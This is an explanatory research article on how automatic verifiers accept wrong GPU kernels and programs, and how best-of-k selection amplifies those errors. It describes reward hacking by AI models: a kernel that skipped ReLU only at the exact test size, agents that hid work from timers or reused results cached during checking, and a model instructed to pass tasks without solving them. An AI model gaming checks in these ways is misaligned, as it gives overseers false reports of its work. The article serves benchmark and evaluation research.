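# Verifier False Positives under Best-of-k Sampling in GPU Kernel Optimisation and Other Automatically Checked Tasks

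## How GPU kernels are checked automatically and why many attempts are sampled

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one computation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs thousands of arithmetic operations at once. AI systems can now write kernels, usually by making many attempts at the same task. An automatic procedure called the verifier checks which attempts are correct and measures how fast they run. Verifiers sometimes accept wrong kernels. Even if this is rare, each further attempt is another chance for a wrong kernel to be accepted, and a rule that keeps the fastest accepted kernel may select it. The same problem arises in ordinary programming tasks and wherever else a test is used to choose among many machine-made candidates. It is especially serious for kernels because the easiest way to make a program fast is to leave out some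 of its work.

### What a faster kernel is worth

Training or running a neural network means executing kernels repeatedly. A kernel can be as simple as adding two lists of numbers, or it can fuse several parts of a network into one program. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, roughly estimates that optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide. Human specialists often cost thousands of dollars per kernel. METR calculated that paying for OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, to optimise a program was worthwhile if the program would run for more than 27 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. The software company Cursor reports that its AI agents, working autonomously for three weeks, achieved an average speedup of 38% across 235 kernel problems.

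How much time a faster kernel saves depends on its share of the total running time. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) uses a standard formula to calculate the saving. If an operation takes a share s of the running time and becomes σ times faster, the program's running time falls by a fraction s(1 − 1/σ). A kernel that runs 1.235 times faster therefore saves about 0.6% if its operation took 3% of the time, and about 7.6% if it took 40%. Companies that run the same model around the clock will pay for savings of that size.

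### What a KernelBench task contains

Much of the research on AI-written kernels uses *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025), a set of 250 tasks. Each task is a short reference program in PyTorch, a widely used Python library for neural networks. The program's `Model` class performs the computation, and its `get_inputs` function generates random input arrays of a fixed size. The AI system has to return a class called `ModelNew` that produces the same outputs in less time. It may replace any of the operations and use any technique or programming language. A hundred tasks consist of a single operation, another hundred chain several operations, and the remaining fifty are whole network architectures.

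The benchmark contains no example solutions. The reference program defines what counts as correct, so a verifier only has to run it alongside the generated program and compare their outputs. Before writing any code, the AI system also receives the whole reference program, including get_inputs, which sets the size and range of the test inputs.

According to *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), KernelBench and every other published benchmark in its family compare outputs on a few inputs of one fixed size, with a hand-picked tolerance.

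### The standard verifier, step by step

The verifier starts by compiling the new program, which catches syntax errors and missing files but doesn't show whether the program uses the new kernel. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's makers, lists cases where a model wrote a kernel in CUDA (Nvidia's language for programming its GPUs) and then never called it. Some versions of the verifier therefore also scan the source text before running anything; Inspect Evals' *KernelBench*, in a UK government library of AI evaluations, does so by default. The scan looks for forbidden shortcuts, such as calls to ready-made libraries. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a kernel skipping part of the computation contains no such call, so the scan would miss it.

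Next the verifier runs both programs on five sets of random inputs, and the new one has to match the reference on all five. Ouyang and colleagues chose testing because no general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on every possible input. To check whether five sets were enough, they tested 100 generated kernels on five sets of inputs and on 100, and found no kernel that was right on some inputs and wrong on others. Fifty kernels passed every test, 19 gave wrong values every time, and the other 31 failed to compile, crashed or returned arrays of the wrong shape.

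That result is weaker than it looks, since all hundred inputs came from the same generator. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined a version of KernelBench whose official inputs lie between 0 and 1. An operation that only affects negative numbers does nothing to these inputs, so a kernel can omit it and still pass, however many sets of inputs the verifier draws. Du and colleagues planted faults in correct kernels and kept the 7,384 faults that they could show at least one input exposed. The standard check missed 16.9% of them. The fixed input sizes also hide faults, because they tend to divide evenly into the blocks that a GPU processes, and then the code for leftover elements never runs. The check missed 22.9% of the faults at these block boundaries.

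The comparison itself allows a margin. If the reference gives y and the new kernel gives y′, the verifier accepts when

|y′ − y| ≤ a + r·|y|

for every element, where a is the absolute and r the relative tolerance. Exact equality would be too strict. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so two correct kernels that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different sums. KernelBench originally set both tolerances to 0.01, a threshold that the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* page itself calls "generous". The later code that Agarwal and colleagues quote uses 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and keeps 0.01 for 16-bit ones.

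A fixed absolute tolerance only works if the correct outputs are much larger than the tolerance. One KernelBench task applies softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, to rows of 393,216 elements. A typical correct output is then about 0.0000025, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes at a tolerance of 0.01. Harsher tests, however, can reject correct kernels. Du and colleagues found that rounding alone pushed a correct kernel outside the tolerance when the inputs were large and of mixed sign. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) reports that KernelBench's tests accept some buggy kernels and reject some correct ones.

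If the outputs match, the verifier times both programs. After three warm-up runs, it measures 100 runs of each and takes the mean. This measurement is valid only if the timer covers all the work and the kernel does the same work when timed as when checked. The computation also has to last long enough to measure. In the original benchmark, the task for ReLU, a very simple operation, took 0.013 milliseconds on an H100, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel could hide any difference in speed between a good kernel and a bad one. The Stanford lab later enlarged the input so that the task took 6.97 milliseconds.

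Finally, the verifier calculates the speedup by dividing the reference's time by the new kernel's time. If the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the kernel takes 1, the speedup is 2×. The speedup is less meaningful when the reference is slow compared with other available implementations. KernelBench normally runs the reference in PyTorch's default mode, which launches operations one by one, although PyTorch also has a compiler that can merge them.

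These assumptions are reasonable because each reduces the compute needed for checking, and the verifier still catches most faulty kernels. But the data company Databricks notes about its own kernel search that an assumption in the evaluation can be enough to give a model a false score, without any exotic exploit.

### The ReLU kernel that did nothing

ReLU replaces every negative number in an array with zero and leaves the other numbers unchanged. In the KernelBench task, the input is a 4,096 by 393,216 array of about 1.6 billion random numbers, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. None is negative, so the correct output is the same as the input.

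Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had written a program that made use of this. It returns its input unchanged if the size is exactly 4,096 by 393,216, and runs a genuine ReLU kernel for any other size.

The verifier recorded a 374× speedup, the highest in the benchmark, for a kernel that simply returned an array unchanged. The program compiled, and its output matched the reference exactly on the random inputs, so neither a stricter tolerance nor a hundred more sets of inputs from the same generator would have made a difference. The kernel failed when Zhang and colleagues tested it on negative inputs in a corrected version of the benchmark.

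### Why many attempts

Let p, the solve rate, be the probability that one attempt at a given task is correct, and k the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) calls this quantity coverage. Coverage never falls as k grows, and it rises quickly even when p is small. At p = 4%, it is 34% after ten attempts and 98% after a hundred.

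Coverage of a whole benchmark rises more slowly with repeated attempts than the average p would predict, because p differs from task to task. Ouyang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, wrote a correct kernel faster than PyTorch's on 4% of the tasks that chain several operations when given one attempt, and on 37% when given a hundred. On 34 of the single-operation tasks, all variants of convolution, it never produced a correct kernel in a hundred attempts. Iyengar describes the same pattern in mathematics. A small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solved problems on 27% of attempts on average, which would give 96% coverage after ten attempts if all problems were equally hard. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

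Current models need fewer attempts to write a correct kernel. Martínez and Sorensen write that most frontier models now pass most of KernelBench easily. Sampling many attempts is still useful because correct kernels differ in speed, and the fastest of many is likely to beat the first. METR made 300 attempts per task with most of its models, and speedups were still rising at the end.

Best-of-k means making k attempts and keeping the accepted one with the highest score, which for kernels is the fastest. Zhang and colleagues used k = 5. METR added a fallback that kept the reference program if no attempt beat it, so its reported speedup could never drop below 1. First-accepted selection means sampling until the verifier accepts an attempt and keeping that one, whatever its score. It suits pass-or-fail tasks where any passing solution will do. If attempts are independent, it is as likely to yield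 a correct solution as a random pick from all the accepted ones.

Both rules work with acceptance, because correctness is not directly visible. The same goes for the usual way of reporting the benefit of more attempts, pass@k. The Stanford lab estimates it by drawing n samples per task, counting the c correct ones, and averaging

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

over the tasks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. In practice c is the number of samples that the verifier accepted. A rising pass@k curve can therefore owe part of its rise to wrong kernels.

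### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A false positive is an attempt that the verifier accepts although it does not do the task. A false negative is a valid solution that the verifier rejects. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at one task, with these invented results:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 190 | 10 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Wrong | 8 (false positives) | 792 | 800 |
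| Total | 198 | 802 | 1,000 |

The solve rate p is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. The false acceptance rate f is the probability that the verifier accepts an attempt, given that the attempt is wrong: 8 out of 800, or 1%. False positives per attempt, q, is the probability that a single attempt is both wrong and accepted. It equals (1 − p)f, here 0.8 × 1% = 0.8%. The false share is the fraction of accepted solutions that are wrong, 8 out of 198, or about 4%. In general, if t is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct attempt (95% in the table), the false share among accepted attempts is

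q / (pt + q).

Iyengar uses precision, which is one minus this fraction. The term "false share" also applies to the solutions that a selection rule keeps, and under best-of-k their false share can differ from that of all accepted attempts.

The false share depends heavily on how hard the task is. If p = 1%, then 10 of 1,000 attempts are correct and 990 are wrong. The same verifier accepts between 9 and 10 of the correct attempts and about 10 of the wrong ones, so about half of the attempts it accepts are wrong, even though its false acceptance rate is still 1%.

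The phrase "false positive rate" has two meanings in this literature. Iyengar uses it for f, as statisticians generally do, while other authors use it for the false share. In the hard task just described, the same verifier has a false positive rate of 1% in the first sense and about 51% in the second.

The value of f depends on the mistakes in the attempts as well as on the verifier. Du and colleagues found that the standard KernelBench check missed 8.7% of planted arithmetic faults but 78.6% of planted numerical-precision faults. Their overall miss rate of 16.9% applies to the mixture of faults they planted, and a model that makes different mistakes will have a different f.

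### Accidents and exploits

An exploit is a specific way of passing a verifier without doing the task, and reward hacking is the general practice of scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. Zhang and colleagues call the ReLU kernel deliberate reward hacking. The size check alone would be weak evidence, because programmers legitimately tune kernels to one input size, as Zhang and colleagues accept. The stronger evidence is that the same program contains a genuine ReLU kernel and bypasses it only when the input is exactly the size used in the test. The intent is still inferred from the finished code, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for writing it that way.

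Another GPT-5.5 kernel seems to have passed by accident. Its task included group normalisation, which rescales numbers using their mean and variance. The kernel computed the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This textbook shortcut needs only one pass over the data but loses accuracy when the two terms are nearly equal. The error stayed below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but reached 0.236 when Zhang and colleagues tripled the inputs. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar case on the softmax task, where a kernel normalised blocks of 1,024 elements instead of whole rows, so that each row added up to 384 instead of 1. The verifier accepted it with a speedup of 1.741×, and for two days they thought it was their best result.

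A selection rule treats accidental bugs and deliberate exploits the same way, because it uses only the verdict and the running time. Every attempt that is wrong and accepted counts towards q, whatever the reason. Whether a thousand attempts include eight careless bugs that pass or eight deliberate exploits that pass, q is the same, and so is the chance that first-accepted selection ends in a wrong solution. Under best-of-k, the result also depends on how fast the wrong kernels run, regardless of motive. The difference between an accident and an exploit starts to matter when the model has access to the scores of earlier attempts, because it can then repeat a trick that worked.

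## How false positives accumulate when any accepted attempt will do

Suppose a model makes k attempts at one task, starting afresh each time, and every attempt has the same probability q of being a false positive. A single attempt avoids this with probability 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, all k avoid it with probability (1 − q)^k, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

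If q is 1%, a false positive is unlikely in five attempts but almost certain in 300, the number METR made per task with most of its models.

| Attempts (k) | Chance of a false positive, q = 1% | kq | Chance of a false positive, q = 0.1% | kq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 50% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 100% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 300% | 25.9% | 30% |

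The product kq is the expected number of false positives among the k attempts. The chance of getting at least one can't exceed that number, so kq is also an upper bound on that chance. The bound holds even if the attempts aren't independent, because expectations add either way. If q varies between attempts, the sum of the individual probabilities replaces kq. The bound is close when kq is small and useless once kq passes 100%.

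The chance of any false positive over 300 attempts stays below 5% if q is below 0.05/300, or one in 6,000.

Treating the attempts as independent is reasonable when the model gets the same prompt each time and doesn't see its earlier work. If it always wrote the same program, 300 attempts would be no more likely to produce a false positive than one.

### The success formula and its ceiling

A false positive does no harm unless the selection rule keeps it. First-accepted selection stops at the first attempt the verifier accepts, so it may never reach a false positive that a longer run would have produced.

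Each attempt ends in one of three ways. It is correct and the verifier accepts it, with probability pt, where p is the solve rate and t the probability that the verifier accepts a correct attempt. It is wrong and the verifier accepts it, with probability q. Otherwise the verifier rejects it, with probability 1 − pt − q. For the rule to return a correct solution on attempt number i, the verifier must reject the first i − 1 attempts and then accept a correct one. The probability of that is

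(1 − pt − q)^(i − 1) · pt.

Adding this up for i = 1 to k gives a geometric series, whose sum is the probability of ending with a correct solution:

S(k) = pt / (pt + q) · [1 − (1 − pt − q)^k].

This formula is the single-model case of a more general one that Iyengar proved in October 2026 for attempts drawn from several models. The factor in square brackets is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of k attempts. The fraction in front of it is the probability that an accepted solution is correct. That fraction doesn't contain k, so making more attempts raises the chance of getting an accepted solution but doesn't make that solution more likely to be correct. As k grows, the bracketed factor approaches 1 and S(k) approaches a ceiling of pt / (pt + q).

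If a verifier accepts 1% of wrong attempts (f = 1%) and never rejects a correct one (t = 1), then on a task with a 20% solve rate, q is 0.8% and the ceiling is 0.2/0.208, or about 96%. On a task with a 1% solve rate, q is 0.99% and the ceiling is about 50%.

| Attempts (k) | p = 20%: correct | wrong | nothing accepted | p = 1%: correct | wrong | nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.2% | 2.6% | 31.2% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 90.4% |
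| 50 | 96.2% | 3.8% | under 0.1% | 31.9% | 31.5% | 36.6% |
| 300 | 96.2% | 3.8% | under 0.1% | 50.1% | 49.6% | 0.2% |

On the harder task, 300 attempts contain a correct solution 95% of the time, but first-accepted selection returns one only half the time. On the easier task, 300 attempts contain at least one false positive 91% of the time, but first-accepted selection returns a wrong solution less than 4% of the time because it stops after about five attempts on average.

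Iyengar also bounds the loss from false positives. With the same t but no false positives, the rule would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − pt)^k. False positives reduce this by at most kq. On the harder task, the loss is about 0.1 percentage points after five attempts and 45 points after 300. A team that tests a verifier with only a few attempts per task could easily conclude that its false positives don't matter.

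The ceiling is easiest to read as odds. Wrong solutions stand to correct ones, among those accepted, in the ratio

(f / t) · (1 − p) / p.

Cutting f by a factor of ten cuts these odds by the same factor, which raises the ceiling on the harder task from 50% to 91%. False negatives lower the ceiling, because each rejected correct solution gives a wrong one another chance to be accepted first. If the verifier rejects half of the correct attempts at the harder task, the ceiling falls from 50% to 34%. If f were zero, false negatives would be harmless, since the model could always try again.

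### Why the false share rises across a benchmark

For a single task, a solution accepted on the 200th attempt is just as likely to be wrong as one accepted on the first. Across a whole benchmark, however, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong usually rises with k. This is because easy tasks get an accepted solution early, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where they are more often wrong.

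In a hypothetical benchmark checked by the verifier above, half the tasks have a solve rate of 20% and the other half have a solve rate of 1%.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Easy tasks with an accepted solution | Hard tasks with an accepted solution | False share of all accepted solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8% | 2.0% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 9.6% | 9.4% |
| 50 | 100% | 63.4% | 21.7% |
| 300 | 100% | 99.8% | 26.8% |

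After 20 rejected attempts, about 99% of the tasks still open are hard. A solution that the verifier accepts on attempt 21 is wrong 44% of the time, compared with 8% on the first attempt. The verifier is no worse at attempt 21, but a long run of rejections is evidence that the task is hard, and an accepted solution to a hard task is more likely to be wrong.

The example keeps f the same for both kinds of task. If the verifier also accepts more of the wrong attempts at hard tasks, the false share rises faster.

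### Weaker models and thin tests

Some programming benchmarks can be used to measure this because they have both a short and a long set of tests for the same tasks. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks. Each task comes with a few unit tests, which run the program on example inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Extended versions of the collections, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests. Stroebl and colleagues treated the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the truth, so a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones was a false positive.

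One such program was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list. It also converted each number to an integer, which the original tests could not detect because they contained only integers. Another sorted number words such as "three" and "one" but dropped repeated words.

They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. They also removed tasks whose tests looked unreliable, leaving 150 tasks in HumanEval+ and 321 in MBPP+. In 28 of the removed MBPP+ tasks, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it, mainly because the test code mishandled very large numbers. Counting those programs as false positives would have exaggerated the effect. Some doubtful cases probably remain, since the task descriptions often don't specify what to do with an empty list, and a program can fail an extended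 test because it handles one differently than the test expects.

Across models, the false share fell almost linearly as single-attempt accuracy rose. Repeated sampling can raise a weak model's accuracy only up to a ceiling, which is the probability that an accepted program is correct. If a stronger model's single-attempt accuracy is above that ceiling, the weaker model cannot match it with any number of attempts. Several models had ceilings below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison.

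The models date from 2022 to 2024 and include CodeGen, Vicuna, Code Llama, Cohere's Command family and Llama 3.1. The percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the argument about ceilings applies to models of any age. The estimates are least certain for the weakest models. Command Light produced no accepted program for a substantial share of the HumanEval+ tasks, even in 1,000 attempts, so its ceiling on those tasks is unknown.

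Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct, and the gap between strong and weak models was wider on those tasks. The false positives were also less likely than correct programs to follow instructions about naming, line length and comments.

Iyengar reanalysed the same programs in 2026 and found a pattern that at first seems to contradict this one. On HumanEval+, the false acceptance rate f rose with a model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between f and accuracy was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval+ and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP+. Three models had the same ordering on CodeContests, a set of competition problems for which Iyengar ran 80,403 programs, the only new data in the analysis.

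Iyengar presents this as a replication, but f and the false share are different quantities, and here they move in opposite directions. A strong model makes few mistakes, but they are subtle and pass a thin set of tests more often. Suppose a strong model solves 85% of tasks and has f = 31%, while a weak one solves 10% and has f = 1.5% (the solve rates are invented). The false share is then 5% for the strong model and 12% for the weak one.

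The strong model nevertheless produces more false positives per attempt (q = 4.7% against 1.4%). First-accepted selection avoids most of them because the strong model usually gets a correct program accepted first, but a rule that searches all accepted attempts can still select a false positive that comes later.

For verifiers that give a score, the rise in f may result from where the pass mark is set. Iyengar used 19 reward models (neural networks trained to score answers) to grade a larger and a smaller Llama model on mathematics problems. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers more often from the larger model. When Iyengar set the pass mark separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine did. Unit tests give only a pass or fail, so they have no pass mark to adjust.

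### When a wrong solution has a cost

S(k) never falls as k grows, so if a wrong solution is no worse than no solution, the only drawback of more attempts is the computing they use. More attempts can do harm when a wrong solution causes damage, for instance because someone deploys a program with a hidden bug.

Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a reward of 1, an unsolved task 0, and a wrong program a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They then calculated the average reward on HumanEval for every limit up to 200 attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero, meaning the model should not attempt the tasks. They averaged over 1,000 random orderings of the same 200 programs per task, which smooths the curves but adds no new programs.

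The best limit on attempts is not always low. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of false positives rose only gradually with the number of attempts, and the best limit was much higher when the penalty for wrong programs was small. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

A finite optimum of this kind cannot arise on a single task. Let c be the penalty for a wrong solution. Nothing about the task changes between attempts, so every attempt that the rule reaches has the same expected value, pt − cq. If this value is positive, the rule should keep sampling until the verifier accepts something, and if it is negative, the rule should never start. Subtracting a fixed amount for each attempt lowers all their values equally, so it doesn't create a stopping point either.

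Stroebl and colleagues use a simple model with two kinds of task, based on values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total and have a solve rate of 87%, while hard tasks make up the other 42% and have a solve rate of 13%. The verifier accepts every correct program and 25% of wrong ones.

At a cost of 1, an attempt at an easy task is worth 0.87 − 0.0325, or about 0.84. An attempt at a hard task is worth 0.13 − 0.2175, or about −0.09. Weighting these values by the share of tasks still open gives the contribution of each successive attempt:

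| Attempt | From easy tasks | From hard tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.486 | −0.037 | +0.449 |
| 2 | +0.047 | −0.024 | +0.023 |
| 3 | +0.005 | −0.016 | −0.011 |
| 4 | +0.0005 | −0.010 | −0.010 |

The best limit is two attempts. By the third, almost all the easy tasks have an accepted solution, and the remaining attempts go mostly to tasks on which an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. With no limit, the average reward is 0.432, slightly less than the 0.449 from a single attempt. The best limit falls to one attempt at a cost of 2 and to zero at a cost of 10. Below a cost of about 0.6, even the hard tasks are worth attempting, so there is no reason to limit attempts.

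Differing difficulty is necessary here but not sufficient. The tasks on which sampling loses value must also go longer than the others without an accepted attempt. If wrong programs pass easily on some tasks, the verifier accepts them in the first few attempts, before a limit of five or ten takes effect.

### Mathematics problems that took more attempts

Human raters have found the same rise in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, a study of how to choose training examples, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions to each problem. Their verifier checked only the final answer against the reference answer, so its false positives were solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. In one extreme case, a Llama model's solution to a question about √2 broke down into strings of unrelated words, then ended with the correct value, 2.414.

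Rao and colleagues grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get an accepted solution. Three mathematicians with PhDs checked 100 randomly chosen accepted solutions from each group, without knowing which group each solution came from. Two language models also judged 1,000 accepted solutions per group.

| Attempts needed | False share, human raters | False share, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | False share, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
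|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The difference between 28% and 49% is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 28% and 35% could be. Only one rater saw each solution, so the study cannot show how often two raters would have disagreed. The first group also leaves out the easiest problems, where both of the first two solutions passed. The false share on those is probably below 28%.

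The same upward trend appeared in both language models' results, but their false positive counts were only roughly a quarter to a half of the human figures. A team that relied on either model to audit its verifier would have seriously underestimated its false positives.

Rao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the trend. If only one of N attempts passes, the pass rate is probably near 1/N. If the verifier accepts 1% of wrong attempts, false positives can account for about a tenth of accepted solutions at a pass rate of one in ten, and all of them at one in a hundred. Assuming that every solve rate is equally likely, they prove that the expected share of false positives among accepted solutions rises with every increase in N. The proof uses the same false-positive rate, f, for every problem, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

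### Uneven exploitability

Tasks can also differ in how easily a wrong attempt passes, which affects how to interpret an average q. If q averages 1% across a benchmark, every task might have q = 1%, or 2% of tasks might have q = 50% and the rest q = 0.

| Attempts (k) | Tasks with a false positive, q = 1% everywhere | Tasks with a false positive, q = 50% on 2% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
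| 5 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 2% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 2% |

With 1,000 tasks and 300 attempts at each, both cases produce about 3,000 false positives. In the first case, they are spread over about 950 tasks. In the second, they are concentrated in 20 tasks, with about 150 each. Running only one attempt per task would not distinguish the two cases.

Putting the average q into 1 − (1 − q)^k therefore gives an upper limit on the share of tasks affected, and the true share equals it only if q is the same for every task. Because (1 − q)^k is a convex function of q, variation between tasks raises the average chance of avoiding a false positive. This variation also lowers the error rate of first-accepted selection. If every task has a solve rate of 20% and the verifier accepts all correct attempts, the rule eventually returns a wrong solution on 4.8% of tasks in the even case and on 1.4% in the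 concentrated one.

Real verifiers show some of this concentration. On CodeContests, Iyengar found that the false acceptance rate was zero for most problems and high for a few.

An experiment on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, allows a direct test. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had one AI system attack verifiers while another repaired them. To measure how exploitable the original verifiers were, they told Gemini 3.1 Pro to pass 77 tasks without solving them. It had three attempts at each task and could not see the verifier's code.

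The attacks succeeded in 39.2% of attempts. If all tasks had been equally exploitable, at least one of three attempts would have succeeded on 77.5% of them (1 − 0.608³). The actual figure was 55.8%, or 43 of the 77 tasks. After the repairs, 16.7% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, at least one of three attempts would have succeeded on 42% of tasks if all were equally exploitable, but the actual figure was 30.3%.

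These rates don't estimate q in ordinary use, because the model was instructed to cheat. A language model acting as judge also classified some of the successful attacks as legitimate solutions. Excluding those, 31.5% of attempts succeeded and 46.8% of tasks had at least one success. The share of tasks would be 68% if all tasks were equally vulnerable, so the gap remains.

Tasks evidently vary in how easily they can be exploited. When Zhong and colleagues pooled three runs, apparently making nine attempts per task, the share of tasks with a successful attack rose to 70.1%. If all tasks were equally exploitable, the predicted share would have been 99%. The original figures would also fit a benchmark in which attacks succeeded 68% of the time on 58% of tasks and never on the others, but then the extra attempts would have added almost nothing. Some tasks evidently have a low but nonzero success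 rate, so the share keeps rising with more attempts even after the easy tasks have been exploited.

The remaining 30% of tasks were also vulnerable. When Zhong and colleagues gave the model descriptions of eight exploits that people had devised, at least one of these attacks succeeded on every task across the pooled runs. A value of q near zero may therefore mean only that the model has not yet found an exploit that works.

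For GPU kernels, how evenly the risk is spread across tasks depends on the flaw. The kernel that returned its ReLU input unchanged passed because that task's inputs were never negative, and most other tasks can't be passed this way. But KernelBench tasks share the code that compares outputs and measures time, so a flaw in that code exposes all of them. This brings the benchmark closer to the case where risk is spread evenly, in which 300 attempts at q = 1% affect 95% of tasks.

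## Why selecting the fastest kernel favours false positives

First-accepted selection often stops before it reaches a rare false positive. Best-of-k draws all k samples and keeps the fastest accepted kernel, so it selects a false positive whenever the samples include one that runs faster than every correct kernel.

### When every false positive is faster

Suppose that any false positive beats any correct kernel. The winner is then wrong whenever at least one attempt is a false positive, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. The winner is correct with probability

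(1 − q)^k − (1 − pt − q)^k,

where the first term is the chance of no false positive and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts nothing.

For the earlier task with a 20% solve rate and q = 0.8%, the two selection rules give:

| Attempts (k) | First-accepted: correct | First-accepted: wrong | Best-of-k: correct | Best-of-k: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.2% | 2.6% | 64.9% | 3.9% |
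| 15 | 93.2% | 3.7% | 85.6% | 11.4% |
| 50 | 96.2% | 3.8% | 66.9% | 33.1% |
| 300 | 96.2% | 3.8% | 9.0% | 91.0% |

As the number of attempts grows, the share of wrong results levels off at 3.8% with first-accepted selection but keeps rising towards 100% with best-of-k. The best-of-k winner is most likely to be correct at about 15 attempts. By then at least one attempt is probably correct, and further attempts mostly add chances of a false positive. After 300 attempts, the winner is correct less often than a single attempt would be.

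The chance of a false winner never exceeds kq, so q ≤ δ/k keeps it at or below a target δ. When δ is small, q can't be much larger than δ/k without missing the target. With δ = 1% and k = 300, q can be at most about 1 in 30,000. First-accepted selection would meet the same target on this task with a q of about 1 in 500, however many attempts were allowed.

An audit by Zhang and colleagues gives some idea of how far current checks are from that requirement. They made both the tests and the baseline stricter, and 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. Two language models then judged each of these kernels, and both flagged the same six. Four of the six, or 0.9% of the 453, were genuine exploits. One judge also flagged eight kernels whose algebra was incorrect but whose errors stayed within the tolerance.

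These results came from only five attempts per task. If every task carried the same risk and an exploit was always selected when one appeared, the 0.9% rate would rise to about 41% at 300 attempts. The true figure is probably lower, since exploits tend to cluster on certain tasks, but it still seems likely to be well above 1%.

### Why an exploit is usually the fastest

A correct kernel has to read its inputs and write its outputs, and the hardware limits how quickly it can do so. Chun (2026), in *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*, estimated this limit for three kernels of the language model Gemma-4-12B on an AI accelerator made by FuriosaAI. The time needed just to move the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) through memory capped a correct kernel's speedup over the official baselines at about 4.6×, 14.0× and 21.3×. The final kernels came close, at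 3.75×, 11.17× and 19.16×.

An exploit that skips the work or makes the timer read too low has no such limit. The ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged scored 374×, whereas the highest speedup in METR's study was 30×. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), an account of AI agents writing kernels, reports false speedups of more than 1,000× in early runs on one component of large language models. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores kernels against hardware limits, reports agents that hid work from the timer, or stored a result during the correctness check and reused it during the timed run.

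A huge speedup doesn't prove an exploit, however, because the reference program may do avoidable work. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* also lists speedups of 816× to 5,366× for a group of workloads in which a shortcut made the kernel's running time independent of text length.

### How often the highest scores are correct

Real verifiers fall somewhere between the extreme case above and one where speed and correctness are unrelated. Iyengar proved a formula that covers the whole range. Sort the possible scores into bands, from lowest to highest. For each band b, let c_b be the probability that an attempt is correct and scores in that band, r_b the probability that any attempt does, and R_b the probability that an attempt scores in that band or a lower one. The probability that the top-scoring attempt out of k is correct is

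P(k) = Σ_b (R_b^k − R_(b−1)^k) · c_b / r_b.

The bracket is the probability that the best score falls in band b, which happens when all k attempts score in band b or lower, but not all score lower. The fraction c_b / r_b is the band's precision, the share of its attempts that are correct. For kernels, rejected attempts form the lowest band and count as failures.

As k grows, the best score almost always falls in the highest band, so P(k) approaches the precision of that band alone. The ceiling for first-accepted selection is the average precision of all accepted attempts. An invented example shows how far apart the two can be:

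| Speedup | Attempts that are correct | Attempts that are wrong but accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2× | 18% | 0.2% | 98.9% |
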